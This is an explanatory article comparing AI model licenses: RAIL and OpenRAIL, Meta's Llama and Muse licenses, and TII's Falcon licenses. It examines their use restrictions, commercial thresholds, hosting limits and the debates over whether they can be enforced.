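# Responsible AI Licenses compared with the Llama licenses and other custom AI model licenses

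## How OpenRAIL licenses restrict use and leave commerce free

An AI model license sets out what other people may do with a model its developer has published. It matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the weights) anyone can download. Once someone has a copy, the developer can no longer switch it off or monitor what it produces, and the license is about all that binds the user apart from general law. Some developers publish weights under ordinary open source licenses, which let users decide what to use the model for. Others add behavioral-use clauses, which forbid specific purposes such as harassment or disinformation. Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) offer reusable text for such clauses, while Meta, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and other developers have written custom licenses for their own models, often with added commercial limits. Some researchers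 worry that, with so many different licenses, users no longer know what they may do and the restrictions lose force.

OpenRAIL licenses prohibit a list of uses, require anyone who passes the model on to impose the same prohibitions, and otherwise allow any commercial use.

### What a license grants, and what Apache and MIT leave out

Copyright and patent law let an owner exclude others from using a work or an invention. By licensing it, the owner gives up part of that right to whoever accepts the license's terms. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022) lists the minimum parts of a license: a licensor who holds the rights, a licensee who receives permission, a description of the property, and the restrictions, which may concern territory, duration, royalties or behavior. A licensee who violates the restrictions can be sued for breach of contract,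 infringement, or both. A court can then order the use to stop or award damages, as *Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses is Necessary* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) explains. Normally only the owner or the owner's delegate can sue, so the owner must discover the breach and pay the lawyers.

The legal basis for licensing a model is less certain than for licensing a program because, as McDuff and colleagues note, it is unclear how copyright applies to AI systems. A license that is also a contract does not depend on copyright, at least when enforced against someone who agreed to it.

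MIT and Apache 2.0, two of the most common software licenses, let anyone copy, change and sell the work as long as the copyright notice stays on it. Neither limits what the work may be used for. The Open Source Initiative, whose approval most programmers look for, does not count a license as open source if it restricts the field of use. A developer who worried about misuse therefore faced a choice that McDuff and colleagues describe as releasing the code with no restrictions or not releasing it. OpenAI took a middle course in 2019 when it published only a small version of its language model GPT-2. Few university groups could design a staged release like that or hire lawyers to draft their own agreement.

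### Where RAIL came from and what the names mean

The RAIL Initiative, a volunteer group of researchers and lawyers, says in *From RAIL to Open RAIL* that it was founded in 2019, although some of its members date the first licenses to 2018. Those early licenses covered source code and finished software. Contractor and colleagues made the case for this kind of license in a paper they circulated in 2020 and published in 2022. They argued that ethical guidelines for AI had multiplied, but companies followed them voluntarily or not at all, and legislation was slow. A license, they said, could be enforced immediately and would let the people who know a system's weaknesses decide what it shouldn't be used for. They acknowledged that anyone using such a license must be ready to enforce it, and must first work out how to detect violations.

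BigScience, an open research collaboration, brought the idea to large models with BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters. BLOOM's license, dated May 19, 2022, kept Apache 2.0 for the resources used to develop the model and added new conditions for the model itself, according to the preamble in ScanCode LicenseDB's *BigScience RAIL License v1.0* (2022). People then kept asking whether BLOOM was open. Their confusion was understandable, because Meta had just released its OPT-175 and SEER models under terms that also restricted behavior but allowed only research use. The RAIL Initiative's August 2022 announcement, *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, gives this confusion as the reason for a naming scheme.

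Under the scheme, a license counts as a RAIL if it contains behavioral-use clauses and requires anyone who passes on the item or something derived from it to impose at least the same restrictions on the recipients. Letters at the end show what the restrictions cover: D for data, A for an application, M for a model, and S for source code. A license that restricts both a model and its code is a RAIL-MS. The prefix "Open" means that the licensor charges nothing and lets recipients relicense the item and its derivatives as they choose, as long as they keep the use restrictions. This is a narrower meaning than "open" has in "open source".

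Only the "Open" prefix rules out commercial limits, so a plain RAIL may contain them. *Announcing the RAIL License Generator* defines a Research RAIL as one that permits research and excludes commercial purposes. SIL International, which works on indigenous languages, wrote a license that restricts downstream commercial use so that outsiders could not profit while the communities got nothing back. The preamble of SIL AI's *SIL-AI-RAIL-M* gives this as the reason for leaving "Open" out of the name. The RAIL Initiative's *AI Pubs RAIL Licenses* in one place describes its licenses for scientific papers as designed for research use, but two of the four are OpenRAILs that permit commerce. Someone who sees "AI Pubs RAIL" on a model therefore has to look for the words "Research-Use" to tell whether commercial use is allowed.

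### The BigScience OpenRAIL-M, clause by clause

In August 2022, BigScience adapted the BLOOM license into the BigScience OpenRAIL-M, a license for any model (BigScience, 2022). It opens with grants that closely follow Apache 2.0. Every contributor gives the user a perpetual, worldwide, royalty-free and irrevocable copyright license to reproduce, adapt, sublicense and distribute the model. A matching patent license lets the user make, use and sell the model, but it ends if the user files a lawsuit claiming that the model infringes a patent. The accompanying source code gets the same grants but is not subject to the use restrictions.

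The license counts a fine-tuned version of the model, one trained further on new data, as a "derivative." It also counts a separate model trained on the original's outputs to perform similarly, a technique known as distillation. The restrictions therefore still apply to someone who copies a model's behavior without using its weights. "Distribution" includes offering the model over the internet as a hosted service. The license allows anyone to run such a service, but they take on a distributor's duties.

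The forbidden uses stand in an attachment of thirteen items. Some are short:

- "To defame, disparage or otherwise harass others"
- "To provide medical advice and medical results interpretation"
- "To impersonate or attempt to impersonate (e.g. deepfakes) others without their consent"

The ban on false information applies only where the user means to harm others, while the ban on discrimination covers any use that has a discriminatory effect, whatever the user intended. The ban on medical advice covers good advice as well as bad. One restriction permits machine-generated content as long as the user discloses its origin. Another forbids breaking any applicable law, which adds a contractual penalty to conduct that is already illegal.

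Two paragraphs of the license require distributors to pass the restrictions on. Paragraph 4 obliges them to include the restrictions "as an enforceable provision" in any agreement that governs the model or a derivative, and to notify later users. Paragraph 5 adds that they must "require" all users to comply. Distributors must also provide a copy of the license, mark the files they changed and keep the existing notices. They may add any further terms to their own versions. In its FAQ, the RAIL Initiative compares the arrangement to copyleft, the rule in some open source licenses that derived software must carry the same license. The comparison holds only for the restrictions, since a company can close everything else.

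The licensor claims no rights in the outputs. Users are responsible for what they generate and may not use it in ways the license forbids for the model.

Paragraph 7 of the BigScience license lets the licensor restrict use that violates the license, "remotely or otherwise", update the model electronically, and modify its outputs through updates. These powers have little practical effect on weights stored on a private machine. BigCode, a later project, acknowledges in the FAQ for its own license that the model has no built-in mechanism for restricting its use, though a provider that hosts it can revoke a customer's access key. The BigScience license also has no general clause ending the license after a breach, and it calls its grant irrevocable.

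The same paragraph required users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. BigScience had in mind critical failures, where a flawed model might do damage until people replaced it. Users objected that they would have to pay for every upgrade, even to a worse model, and the RAIL Initiative says later versions dropped the duty because of this complaint. Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher and YouTuber, proposed a template without it, OpenRAIL++-M. ScanCode LicenseDB's *BigScience Open RAIL-M2 License* (2022) dates a version of that license for the image generator Stable Diffusion to November 24, 2022. Stable Diffusion's original license, the CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, had kept the duty but removed the items on labeling and impersonation.

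BigCode, a project of the companies Hugging Face and ServiceNow, went further in May 2023 with the license for its code-writing model StarCoder. It dropped the update duty, added a ban on malware and narrowed much of the old list. The text in ScanCode LicenseDB's *BigCode Open RAIL-M v1 License Agreement* differs from its predecessor on these points:

| Subject | BigScience OpenRAIL-M (2022) | BigCode OpenRAIL-M (2023) |
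|---|---|---|
| Machine-generated content | Label it in any context | Label it in public contexts |
| Impersonation | Banned without the person's consent | Banned when the aim is deception |
| Discrimination | Banned by intent or by effect | Banned by intent |
| Medical advice | Banned | Banned as a substitute for professional advice |
| Justice, policing, immigration, asylum | No generating information for these purposes | No fully automated decisions |
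| Malware | No separate item | Banned |

### One model, from release to paid product

Suppose a university laboratory publishes a language model under the BigScience OpenRAIL-M. A start-up downloads the model, fine-tunes it on customer-service conversations and sells the resulting chatbot to online shops for a monthly fee. The RAIL Initiative gives nearly the same example in its FAQ.

The start-up pays the laboratory nothing and needs no permission. It can charge what it likes, and it can keep its fine-tuned weights secret because OpenRAIL-M does not require anyone to publish them. The terms are the same however many customers it has, whereas Meta's Llama 2 license requires separate permission above 700 million monthly users. Because its chatbot is a derivative and its web service counts as distribution, the start-up must include the thirteen restrictions in its terms of service as a binding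 clause and give customers notice of them, along with a copy of the license.

A shop that signs up is bound by the same restrictions. It must tell visitors that a machine writes the replies, and it is accountable for what the chatbot writes. The license forbids a pharmacy from using the chatbot to explain blood tests, even if the answers are excellent. In its announcement, the RAIL Initiative tells users in this position to ask the licensor for separate authorization, which the licensor may refuse.

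The start-up also cannot release its fine-tuned model under Apache 2.0, because that license would not bind the next user to the use restrictions. If it trains a smaller, cheaper model to imitate the chatbot's answers, the same restrictions apply to that model.

If the start-up left the restrictions out of its terms, the laboratory would have to act. The RAIL Initiative's FAQ recommends sending a friendly message first and then, if the model is on a public platform, asking the platform to take it down. It treats a lawsuit as the exception.

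### Who can enforce the terms?

In the January 2023 blog post *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, the lawyer Kyle Mitchell points out that the pass-on requirement obliges distributors to make the restrictions enforceable but leaves unclear who can enforce them. He imagines that BigScience releases a model, another company improves it, and a customer of that company uses the improved version to harass somebody online. He asks whether the victim or BigScience can sue, whether the company in the middle must sue its own customer, and whether it is in breach if it does not. Mitchell could argue several of these points both ways.

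The verbs also troubled Mitchell. Under paragraph 5, distributors must "require" users "to comply", where a lawyer would expect users to "agree", the word that reliably signals a contract. "Require" might also mean anything from putting a clause in the terms of service to threatening violators and taking them to court. Mitchell thought a stronger license could oblige distributors to enforce their terms and report suspected violations up the chain, and could give victims of misuse a right to sue. He suspected that the drafters cared at least partly about expressing concern.

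Five months earlier, the RAIL Initiative had written in its announcement that enforcement is up to the licensor, and that the restrictions deter misuse even when nobody enforces them, because somebody always could. McDuff and colleagues, several of whom belong to the initiative, repeated the argument in 2024 and added that corporations employ legal teams to keep them within the agreements they accept. This is plausible for corporations, but an anonymous harasser has no legal team, and McDuff and colleagues acknowledge that the licenses could prove ineffective. Evidence either way is scarce, and *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) still called for research into whether the licenses work.

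The wording of the 2023 BigCode license comes close to an admission that Mitchell was right about the earlier text. Users now "agree" not to engage in the forbidden uses, and compliance is "a condition to the grants". In American law, breaking a condition of a copyright license can amount to infringement, while breaking a mere promise usually supports only a contract claim. The grants are also no longer called "irrevocable". But the license still does not state whether the original developer can sue a distant downstream user, and it gives victims of misuse no right to sue, so Mitchell's hypothetical harassment case would be nearly as hard to resolve under the new text.

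### Vague restrictions and the people downstream

Kate Downing, a lawyer who writes about open licensing, raised a different objection on her blog in the summer of 2023. She wrote that the restrictions are so vague that some would probably be "unenforceable in a court of law". The word "disparage" could cover a harsh restaurant review, and the ban on exploiting minors "in any way" leaves a court to decide what counts as exploitation.

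Mitchell (2023), in *Where is the rule that makes vague license rules legal no-ops?*, replied that American contract law has no such rule. Courts strike down vague criminal statutes because people never chose to be subject to them, but a judge usually interprets an unclear word in a contract, with a dictionary if need be. Judges can refuse to enforce a whole contract if its essential terms are too indefinite, but they seldom do, and refusing to enforce a license would leave the user with no permission at all. In practice, Mitchell adds, companies worth suing do not openly ignore such terms. The programmer Douglas Crockford released software on the condition that people use it for good and not evil, and he says IBM repeatedly asked for a waiver.

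Mitchell has the stronger argument on the narrow legal point, though neither of his posts cites a ruling on a RAIL. But he describes another problem with vagueness. Broad terms have "splash damage", he writes, because careful firms avoid even uses that are probably allowed rather than pay to settle the question in court. A hospital's lawyers may reject a model over the medical clause for a use that no licensor would have challenged, while someone intent on harassment uses the model anyway.

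RAIL's drafters do not claim to have solved this problem. BigCode says it tried to avoid restrictions that are too generic or so narrow that they miss harmful cases, and it invites comments. Its FAQ explains several items with examples. Its narrower list, which predates Downing's post, removes some of the worst uncertainty, because a firm can check its own intentions far more easily than it can predict every discriminatory effect of a chatbot.

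OpenRAIL licenses also burden the companies in the middle of the chain. Downing, by Mitchell's account, sketched two legal structures that would close the enforcement gaps. Any fix that made distributors police their customers would cost the distributors money, and they already have to fit someone else's list of restrictions into contracts they may have negotiated years ago. To ease this, BigCode lets distributors replace the list with similar restrictions that "accomplish the same purpose", written in their own words and placed in any document that suits them, including product documentation. This saves the start-up's lawyers some work, but the shop, and anyone who builds on the chatbot after it, may receive a list that differs from the one the laboratory published and must judge whether the two are equivalent.

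## Meta's licenses from Llama 2 to Muse Spark Open

Meta released Llama 2, a family of open-weight language models, on July 18, 2023, under a custom license. Like an OpenRAIL license, it let a start-up build a customer-service chatbot on the model for no fee and keep its fine-tuned weights secret. It also prohibited certain uses, but Meta listed them in a separate document. Meta added terms that OpenRAIL licenses lack, including a limit on very large companies and a ban on using Llama to improve other developers' models.

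### How the use policy becomes part of the license

Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023) binds anyone who clicks "I Accept" or uses or distributes any part of the model. Licensees must "adhere to" an acceptable use policy on Meta's website, which the license incorporates "by reference", making it part of the contract as if it were copied out in full. A licensee who breaks the policy therefore breaks the license. Meta may then end the agreement, in which case the licensee must delete the model. The BigScience OpenRAIL-M has no such clause.

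The Llama 2 license gives a web address for its list of prohibited uses, with no date or version number. If Meta rewrote the page in 2024, a company that had accepted the license in 2023 could not tell from the license which list it had agreed to. OpenRAIL-M avoids this uncertainty by attaching its list to the license. Meta later gave each Llama version its own page. In *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms*, a word-for-word comparison, the lawyer Kyle Mitchell noted that Llama 3.1 came with its own new policy. Meta can still edit those pages, and the licenses do not explain what happens if it does.

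Meta's licenses also require less paperwork from companies between the model's developer and its final users. Under OpenRAIL-M, the start-up must write the restrictions into its contracts with the online shops that use its chatbot. Llama 2's license only requires it to give a copy of the agreement to anyone who receives the model or a derivative. From Llama 3 on, the copy goes with the model files, so a shop that only uses the chatbot over the internet need not get one. To make up for this, under the policy the licensee promises not to let others use Llama for the forbidden purposes, so Meta can hold the start-up responsible if a shop harasses people with the chatbot. A careful start-up will put the restrictions in its terms of service anyway, to protect itself.

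Llama 2's litigation clause is much broader than OpenRAIL-M's. A user who sues over a patent on the model loses only the patent license under OpenRAIL-M. Llama 2's terms end all of a user's rights to the model if the user files a suit claiming that the model or its outputs infringe any of the user's intellectual property. For example, a publisher that used Llama 2 and sued Meta, claiming the model infringed the copyright in its books, would lose the license on the day it filed.

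### What each list forbids

The Llama 2 policy's four groups of prohibitions cover breaking the law or violating other people's rights, activities that risk death or bodily harm, deliberate deception, and failure to tell users about a system's known dangers. Later versions keep these groups and add to them. Much of the content overlaps with the thirteen items of the BigScience OpenRAIL-M, but the wording often differs in important ways.

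| Subject | Llama 2 policy | BigScience OpenRAIL-M |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal acts, harassment, defamation, exploiting minors | Banned | Banned |
| False information | Banned when the aim is to deceive | Banned when the aim is to harm |
| Machine-generated content | No passing it off as human work | Must carry a label |
| Discrimination | Banned in jobs, credit, housing and essential services | Banned by intent or by effect |
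| Medicine | No unlicensed practice | No medical advice |
| Military uses and weapons | Banned | No separate item |
| Critical infrastructure, transport, heavy machinery | Banned | No separate item |
| Malware, spam, fake reviews | Banned | No separate item |
| Fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights | No separate item | Banned |
| Justice, policing, immigration and asylum | No separate item | Banned |

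Where one list has no item on a subject, its general ban on illegal acts may still apply. Most malware is criminal, so the lack of a malware entry in the BigScience license gives users little extra freedom. The gaps matter for lawful uses. A police department that wants to predict who will commit a crime can't use a model under the BigScience license, but the Llama 2 policy doesn't rule this out by name. An army planning its supply routes can't use Llama 2, but the BigScience license doesn't rule that out by name. BigScience's drafters worried about institutions using automated systems to judge people, while Meta worried more about physical danger.

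Meta's wording on medicine is easier to comply with. The pharmacy that could not use an OpenRAIL chatbot to explain blood tests could probably use a Llama chatbot, as long as the service did not amount to practicing medicine without a license. Regulators and courts have long been defining unlicensed practice, so the pharmacy's lawyers could consult existing regulations and rulings.

Meta can waive any of these prohibitions for anyone. In November 2024 it opened Llama to American defense and national security agencies and their contractors, although the policy banned military use. A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers at Chinese institutions linked to the People's Liberation Army had built a military tool on an older Llama model. Meta called that use unauthorized but had no way to switch the tool off. The license sends all disputes to courts in California, and it seems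 unlikely that one of them could shut the tool down either.

### The 700-million-user threshold

Unlike OpenRAIL-M, Llama 2's license sets different terms for very large companies. If a company's products had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before the model's release, the company must ask Meta for a separate license. Meta may refuse "in its sole discretion", and the company has no rights to the model until Meta agrees.

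The count includes users of every product that the company or its affiliates offer, whether or not the product contains Llama. A ten-person subsidiary of a technology giant is therefore over the threshold. The license does not define "monthly active user", so it is unclear whether a person who uses two of the company's apps counts twice.

Meta's license applies this test once per model version, on the release date. Llama 2 came out in July 2023, so the test uses the number of users in June 2023. A firm with 650 million users that June can keep using Llama 2 if it reaches 750 million a year later. A firm that had 750 million in June 2023 needs permission, and the license does not lift that requirement if its user count later falls. A firm founded in August 2023 had no users in June, so it can never cross the threshold for Llama 2, however large it grows.

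The later licenses repeat the clause with their own release dates, so each new version requires a new test. The figures below show how five of these licenses would apply to an imaginary firm.

| Model | Release date | Month that counts | Firm's users that month | Permission needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | July 18, 2023 | June 2023 | 650 million | No |
| Llama 3 | April 18, 2024 | March 2024 | 690 million | No |
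| Llama 3.1 | July 23, 2024 | June 2024 | 750 million | Yes |
| Llama 3.2 | September 25, 2024 | August 2024 | 760 million | Yes |
| Llama 4 | April 5, 2025 | March 2025 | 680 million | No |

As of April 2025, this firm may use Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 4 without asking Meta, but it must ask about the two versions in between. Its lawyers need to keep old user statistics to show which models it may run.

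The only companies exempt from the test are those that get Llama as part of a finished product from another licensee. For example, a phone maker with a billion users can buy help-desk software that runs on Llama 3, but it cannot download Llama 3 and build the same software itself.

### Improving other models, and the name "Llama"

Llama 2's license also forbids using the model or its output "to improve any other large language model", except derivatives of Llama 2. Developers often train a weaker model on sample answers written by a stronger one, because this costs far less than paying people to write them. The license lets a laboratory do this to improve its own fine-tuned copy of Llama 2, but not a model it built from scratch or got from another company. OpenRAIL-M allows both, as long as a model trained to imitate the original carries the license's use restrictions.

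Llama 3 kept the ban, and Llama 3.1 dropped it in July 2024, as Mitchell's comparison shows. By then Meta had begun to require publicity. Llama 2's license had required only a line of text in a "Notice" file. Llama 3's license required products to display "Built with Meta Llama 3" prominently on a website, in the interface or in the documentation. Anyone who used Llama 3 to create or improve a model and then released that model also had to begin its name with "Llama 3".

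In Llama 3.1, Meta changed the badge to "Built with Llama" and narrowed the requirement to show it from any product that "uses" the model to one that "contains" it. A travel site that sends its questions to another company's Llama server uses the model, but could fairly argue that its product does not contain it. The 3.1 naming requirement, however, covers models trained on Llama's outputs. The laboratory that could not train its own model on Llama 2's answers may train it on Llama 3.1's, but if it releases the resulting model, the name must start with "Llama", even if the model contains none of Meta's weights.

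Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) repeats both duties. It lets licensees use the name "Llama" only as far as the naming duty requires and makes them follow Meta's brand guidelines. It also assigns to Meta all the goodwill, or reputation attached to the name, that their use of it earns.

### The European exclusion in Llama 3.2 and Llama 4

The acceptable use policy for Llama 3.2 restricts who can use its multimodal models, which take images as well as text. It withholds the license's main grant of rights to these models from people domiciled in the European Union and from companies with their principal place of business there. People who merely use a product that contains such a model are exempt. The exclusion does not appear in the license agreement itself, which grants its rights worldwide and names an Irish subsidiary of Meta as the contracting party for licensees in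 the European Economic Area.

A company in Berlin can run the small text-only models of Llama 3.2 but not the larger ones that process images. It can, however, subscribe to an American service built on the larger ones. The Llama 4 policy repeats the exclusion, and because every Llama 4 model is multimodal, the Berlin company cannot run any of them. Meta had told Axios in July 2024 that it would withhold its multimodal models from the EU because the regulatory environment there was unpredictable.

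Meta's acceptable use policy limits who may have the model based on location, which is unrelated to harmful use. A photo-sorting tool, for example, is as harmless in Berlin as in Boston. Most readers would take the policy for a list of abuses, but the license makes all of it binding, so the limit has the same force as if it were in the license itself. Anyone who checks a Llama model has to read both documents in full.

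### Muse Spark Open and the hosting threshold

Meta launched its next family of models in April 2026 with Muse Spark, whose weights it did not publish. It offered selected partners a private preview and said it hoped to open later versions, as Fortune (2026) reported. In August it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model trained to imitate Muse Spark. Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026) lists the license as Apache 2.0, which has no use restrictions, user threshold or naming requirement.

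Meta returned to custom terms on October 15, 2026, with Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model for coding and long autonomous tasks. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the new Muse Model License has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free.

The commercial limit now applies to companies that sell online access to the model. According to Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, such a company needs a separate agreement with Meta once its gross revenue exceeds $20 million in a 12-month period. A bank with $5 billion in revenue that runs the model for its own staff needs no agreement, and neither does a software company with $50 million that ships the model inside its own program. A hosting company with $8 million in revenue can also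 sell access without an agreement, but as Riley describes the test, it would need one if its revenue later passed $20 million. Under the Llama licenses, growth after the release date made no difference.

The new threshold also applies to different companies. Only a handful have 700 million monthly users, but $20 million a year is a modest sum for a business that rents out expensive chips. TII had put a hosting restriction on one of its Falcon models three years earlier, while OpenRAIL-M has no such restriction.

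Riley reports that the license forbids military and critical infrastructure applications, which the Llama 2 policy had also banned. Products must display the label "Built with Muse Spark Open". Digital Matters' *Muse Spark Open* (2026), a guide for small organizations, adds that Meta does not intend the model for anyone under 18. This matters for a school that wants a homework helper, although a statement about intended users is weaker than a ban. The license also covers other people's versions of the model. Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, a conversion of the model for use with other software, lists the Muse Model License as its license.

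### Safety or market position?

Meta presents its acceptable use policies as a way to promote safe and fair use, and most of their content fits that description. The commercial clauses serve a business purpose. On an earnings call in July 2023, a week after Llama 2 came out, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that companies like Microsoft, Amazon and Google would be reselling the model through their cloud services, and that Meta thought it should get a share of the revenue. He did not expect the sums to be large at first.

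The design of the threshold supports his account. The Llama licenses count a company's users only as of the release date, and they contain no safety conditions that a large company could meet to earn approval. One could justify giving Meta a say in what a company with a billion users does because it can spread harm further than a small one, but that reasoning would also cover companies that grow large after the release date. The clause did keep Google, Apple and Tencent from using Llama without a deal.

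The ban on improving other models is even harder to explain as a safety measure. It mostly held back models that competed with Llama. Meta may have feared that someone would use Llama 2's answers to train a model without safeguards, but the license let anyone fine-tune Llama 2 itself, which can remove safeguards just as well. Meta then lifted the ban for Llama 3.1, its most capable family up to then. A precaution against misuse would more likely have become stricter as the models improved.

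The hosting threshold in the Muse license serves the purpose Zuckerberg described in 2023 more precisely than the user count did. A specialized cloud company with few consumers could sell access to Llama without owing Meta anything. With Muse Spark Open, it must make a deal with Meta once its revenue passes $20 million. Meta's announcement doesn't present the license as a safety measure. Its safety section describes extra training to make the model refuse harmful requests and an evaluation against Meta's own thresholds for severe risks. The license appears in a separate section, in one sentence about free use.

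Muse Glimmer also weakens the case that the use restrictions are meant for safety. Meta designed it to run on consumer hardware, so a lone harasser could use it more easily than any other Muse model, yet it is the one Meta released without behavioral-use clauses. Muse Spark Open needs about a terabyte of memory, which few individuals own, though anyone can rent access. Meta could reply that a much stronger model can do more damage and deserves stricter terms. That would be reasonable for military uses, but it would not explain why the stricter terms include a revenue test.

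Meta still has legitimate reasons for the commercial clauses. Training a model of this size is expensive, and a company that expects a share of the hosting revenue has more reason to publish the weights. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, has said that Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons but wants to offer good open alternatives (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). If Meta had been forced to choose between OpenRAIL terms and no release, it might well have chosen not to release Muse Spark Open. For most developers, who host nothing and have far fewer than 700 million users, complying with the commercial clauses in practice means displaying a badge on a website and paying for some hours of a lawyer's time.

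## Falcon's TII licenses and other companies' custom terms

TII, a publicly funded research institute, tried several combinations of use restrictions and commercial limits over nineteen months. Its first license for the Falcon language models required royalties but did not prohibit any specific use, while its December 2024 license requires no payment and prohibits four uses.

### Royalties, then Apache 2.0

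In May 2023, two months before Llama 2 came out, TII (2023) offered six Falcon models, the largest with 40 billion parameters, under a license partly based on Apache 2.0. Anyone who expected revenue directly from using a model had to apply to TII for permission. TII would charge a royalty on yearly revenue from the model above $1 million, at 10% unless it specified another rate. The start-up with the customer-service chatbot would have owed nothing on sales of $800,000, but would still have needed permission. On sales of $3 million, it would have owed $200,000 at the 10% rate.

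Users who earned nothing from Falcon but distributed a derivative had to use the same unmodified license and provide the "Source", which the license defines to include training data. Letting outsiders use the derivative by any means counted as distribution, so a charity that fine-tuned Falcon on letters from its clients and put the chatbot on its website would have had to let the public download the letters. Commercial licensees, who had TII's permission, could set their own terms and keep their data private.

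Within months, TII dropped the royalties and moved Falcon 40B to plain Apache 2.0. By October, *Falcon 180B, open source AI and control over compute* (2023), from the European think tank Open Future, said the model had been released under Apache and did not mention the royalties.

### The four forbidden uses of Falcon 180B

For its much larger Falcon 180B, TII (2023) wrote a new license in September 2023. It again started from Apache's text, but this time it allowed most commercial use for free, restricted hosting and added an acceptable use policy. TII's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) forbids using the model:

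- in any way that breaks an applicable law or regulation
- to exploit or harm "minors and/or living beings in any way", or to attempt it
- to produce or spread verifiably false information in order to harm others
- to defame, disparage or otherwise harass others

The last item uses the same words as the BigScience OpenRAIL-M, but TII's policy omits most of that license's thirteen items, including those on medical advice, discrimination, policing and labels on machine-generated text. The pharmacy that wanted a chatbot to explain blood tests could use Falcon, as long as local law allowed it.

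Falcon's shorter list is still stricter in places. Taken literally, the ban on harming "living beings" would stop a pest-control firm from using Falcon to plan its rounds. A lawyer could also cite the ban against military uses, which the policy doesn't name. TII seems unlikely to sue a pest-control firm, but a company that wants to be sure of its rights can't rely on that.

As under OpenRAIL-M, distributors must include the use restrictions in their own agreements. They must also pass on the hosting restrictions "as set out in Section 8", but those restrictions are in Section 9, and Section 8 covers trademarks. A judge would probably disregard the error, but if many developers had shared the same text, someone would likely have caught it sooner.

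### Who may host Falcon 180B?

The license defines "Hosting Use" as offering other people "shared instances or managed services" based on the model through an API. This includes letting customers get answers from the model or fine-tune it, even if the host has already fine-tuned it. Anyone who wants to offer such a service must apply to TII, which can grant a separate license. The public text gives no price, no criteria for approval and no revenue below which a host is exempt.

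An insurance company may rent servers from a cloud provider, install Falcon 180B on them and have it summarize claims. TII's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that companies may run the model on their "own or leased infrastructure", and that the provider may lease them the machines. The insurer could also sell an app built on the model, because the license exempts products that use it "in the background".

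A cloud provider that installs one copy of Falcon 180B and charges customers to send it prompts needs TII's permission before serving the first customer, however small its revenue.

It is less clear whether the license restricts a provider that runs a separate copy for each customer. TII writes in the FAQ that the license restricts only shared instances, but the license also mentions "managed services". TII also writes there that the restriction is on "monetizing" access, but the definition in the license doesn't mention money, so a university that gave other universities free API access would probably need permission too. TII tells FAQ readers to rely on the full license, so a cautious host would ask TII in both cases.

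### Judging the two kinds of restriction separately

Open Future argued that Falcon's behavioral-use restrictions and its hosting restriction should be judged separately, even though either one alone keeps the license from being open source. Behavioral-use restrictions are meant to reduce the risks of AI, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that justifies the loss of freedom. The hosting restriction, which Open Future called anti-competitive, controls who may sell access to the model.

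Open Future also thought the clause showed how much power the companies that own the computers have. Most organizations, including public ones, cannot run a large model on their own machines and have to rent access from a few cloud companies. TII had trained Falcon 180B on Amazon's cloud, Amazon was already offering the model there, and the hosting restriction did not seem to bind it. Open Future concluded that the restriction could be seen as protecting this relationship and strengthening Amazon, rather than limiting the power of cloud companies.

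The conclusion about Amazon is partly guesswork, since Open Future acknowledges that no information about the partnership was public. Amazon may have applied for permission and received it. Even so, its competitors had to ask TII for a right that Amazon apparently already had, so the effect on competition would be much the same.

The general argument holds up better, because TII later removed the hosting section from its licenses and kept the section on acceptable use. It did this for Falcon 2 11B in May 2024 (TII, 2024) and for Falcon Mamba 7B that August. In December 2024 it wrote a general license that covers any model TII marks with the license's notice, so later models don't need a new one. TII's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024) for Falcon 3 repeats the four bans from 2023.

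| Falcon license | Forbidden uses | Commercial limit |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023, first six models | None listed | Permission, then by default 10% of revenue from the model above $1 million a year |
| Apache 2.0, Falcon 40B | None | None |
| September 2023, Falcon 180B | Four | Permission to host |
| May 2024, Falcon 2 11B | Those in TII's policy | None |
| December 2024, Falcon 3 and any other model TII marks | Four | None |

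TII doesn't seem to have relied on the hosting restriction to prevent misuse. The public license doesn't mention any duty for hosts to monitor for abuse, and TII dropped the restriction eight months later while keeping the list of forbidden uses. Still, a developer might want to choose its hosts carefully for safety reasons, since a host can watch for abuse and cut off a customer, and TII could have written monitoring duties into its separate hosting licenses.

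TII also relaxed its treatment of models trained on Falcon's output. The first license counted them as derivatives, but the later ones leave them out of the definition and only forbid using the output to create something for a purpose that conflicts with the policy. A laboratory can therefore train a model on Falcon 3's output with fewer obligations than if it used the output of a model under OpenRAIL-M. Anyone who publicly announces a derivative still has to state that it uses TII's technology.

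### A policy that can change after the download

Every license TII has written since Falcon 180B defines the acceptable use policy as the "latest version from time to time" on its website. Users must comply with it "at all times" and "should monitor the web address" for changes, so a new version clearly applies to people who already have the model. Meta's licenses are unclear about whether a later edit does. Someone who downloaded a model under the BigScience OpenRAIL-M in 2022, by contrast, will still have to follow the same thirteen use restrictions in 2032.

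Suppose a company downloads Falcon 3 in January 2025, spends a year fine-tuning it to explain medical test results, and sells the product to clinics. If TII then adds a ban on medical advice to its policy, the company is immediately in breach of the license, even though it has done nothing new. The "perpetual" and "irrevocable" grant doesn't protect the company, because the grant is subject to the license's terms, which require compliance with the latest policy.

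So a business cannot know what obligations it will have to TII in future. The licenses don't provide for a notice period, exempt existing products or limit the subjects a new ban may cover. They also don't specify a governing law, so it is hard to predict which new restrictions a court would enforce. The business's customers face the same uncertainty because its contracts with them must incorporate the policy. TII promises somewhat more to users of its Falcon mobile app. Under terms from November 2025, it will post updates with a new date and notify users of important changes where the law requires it.

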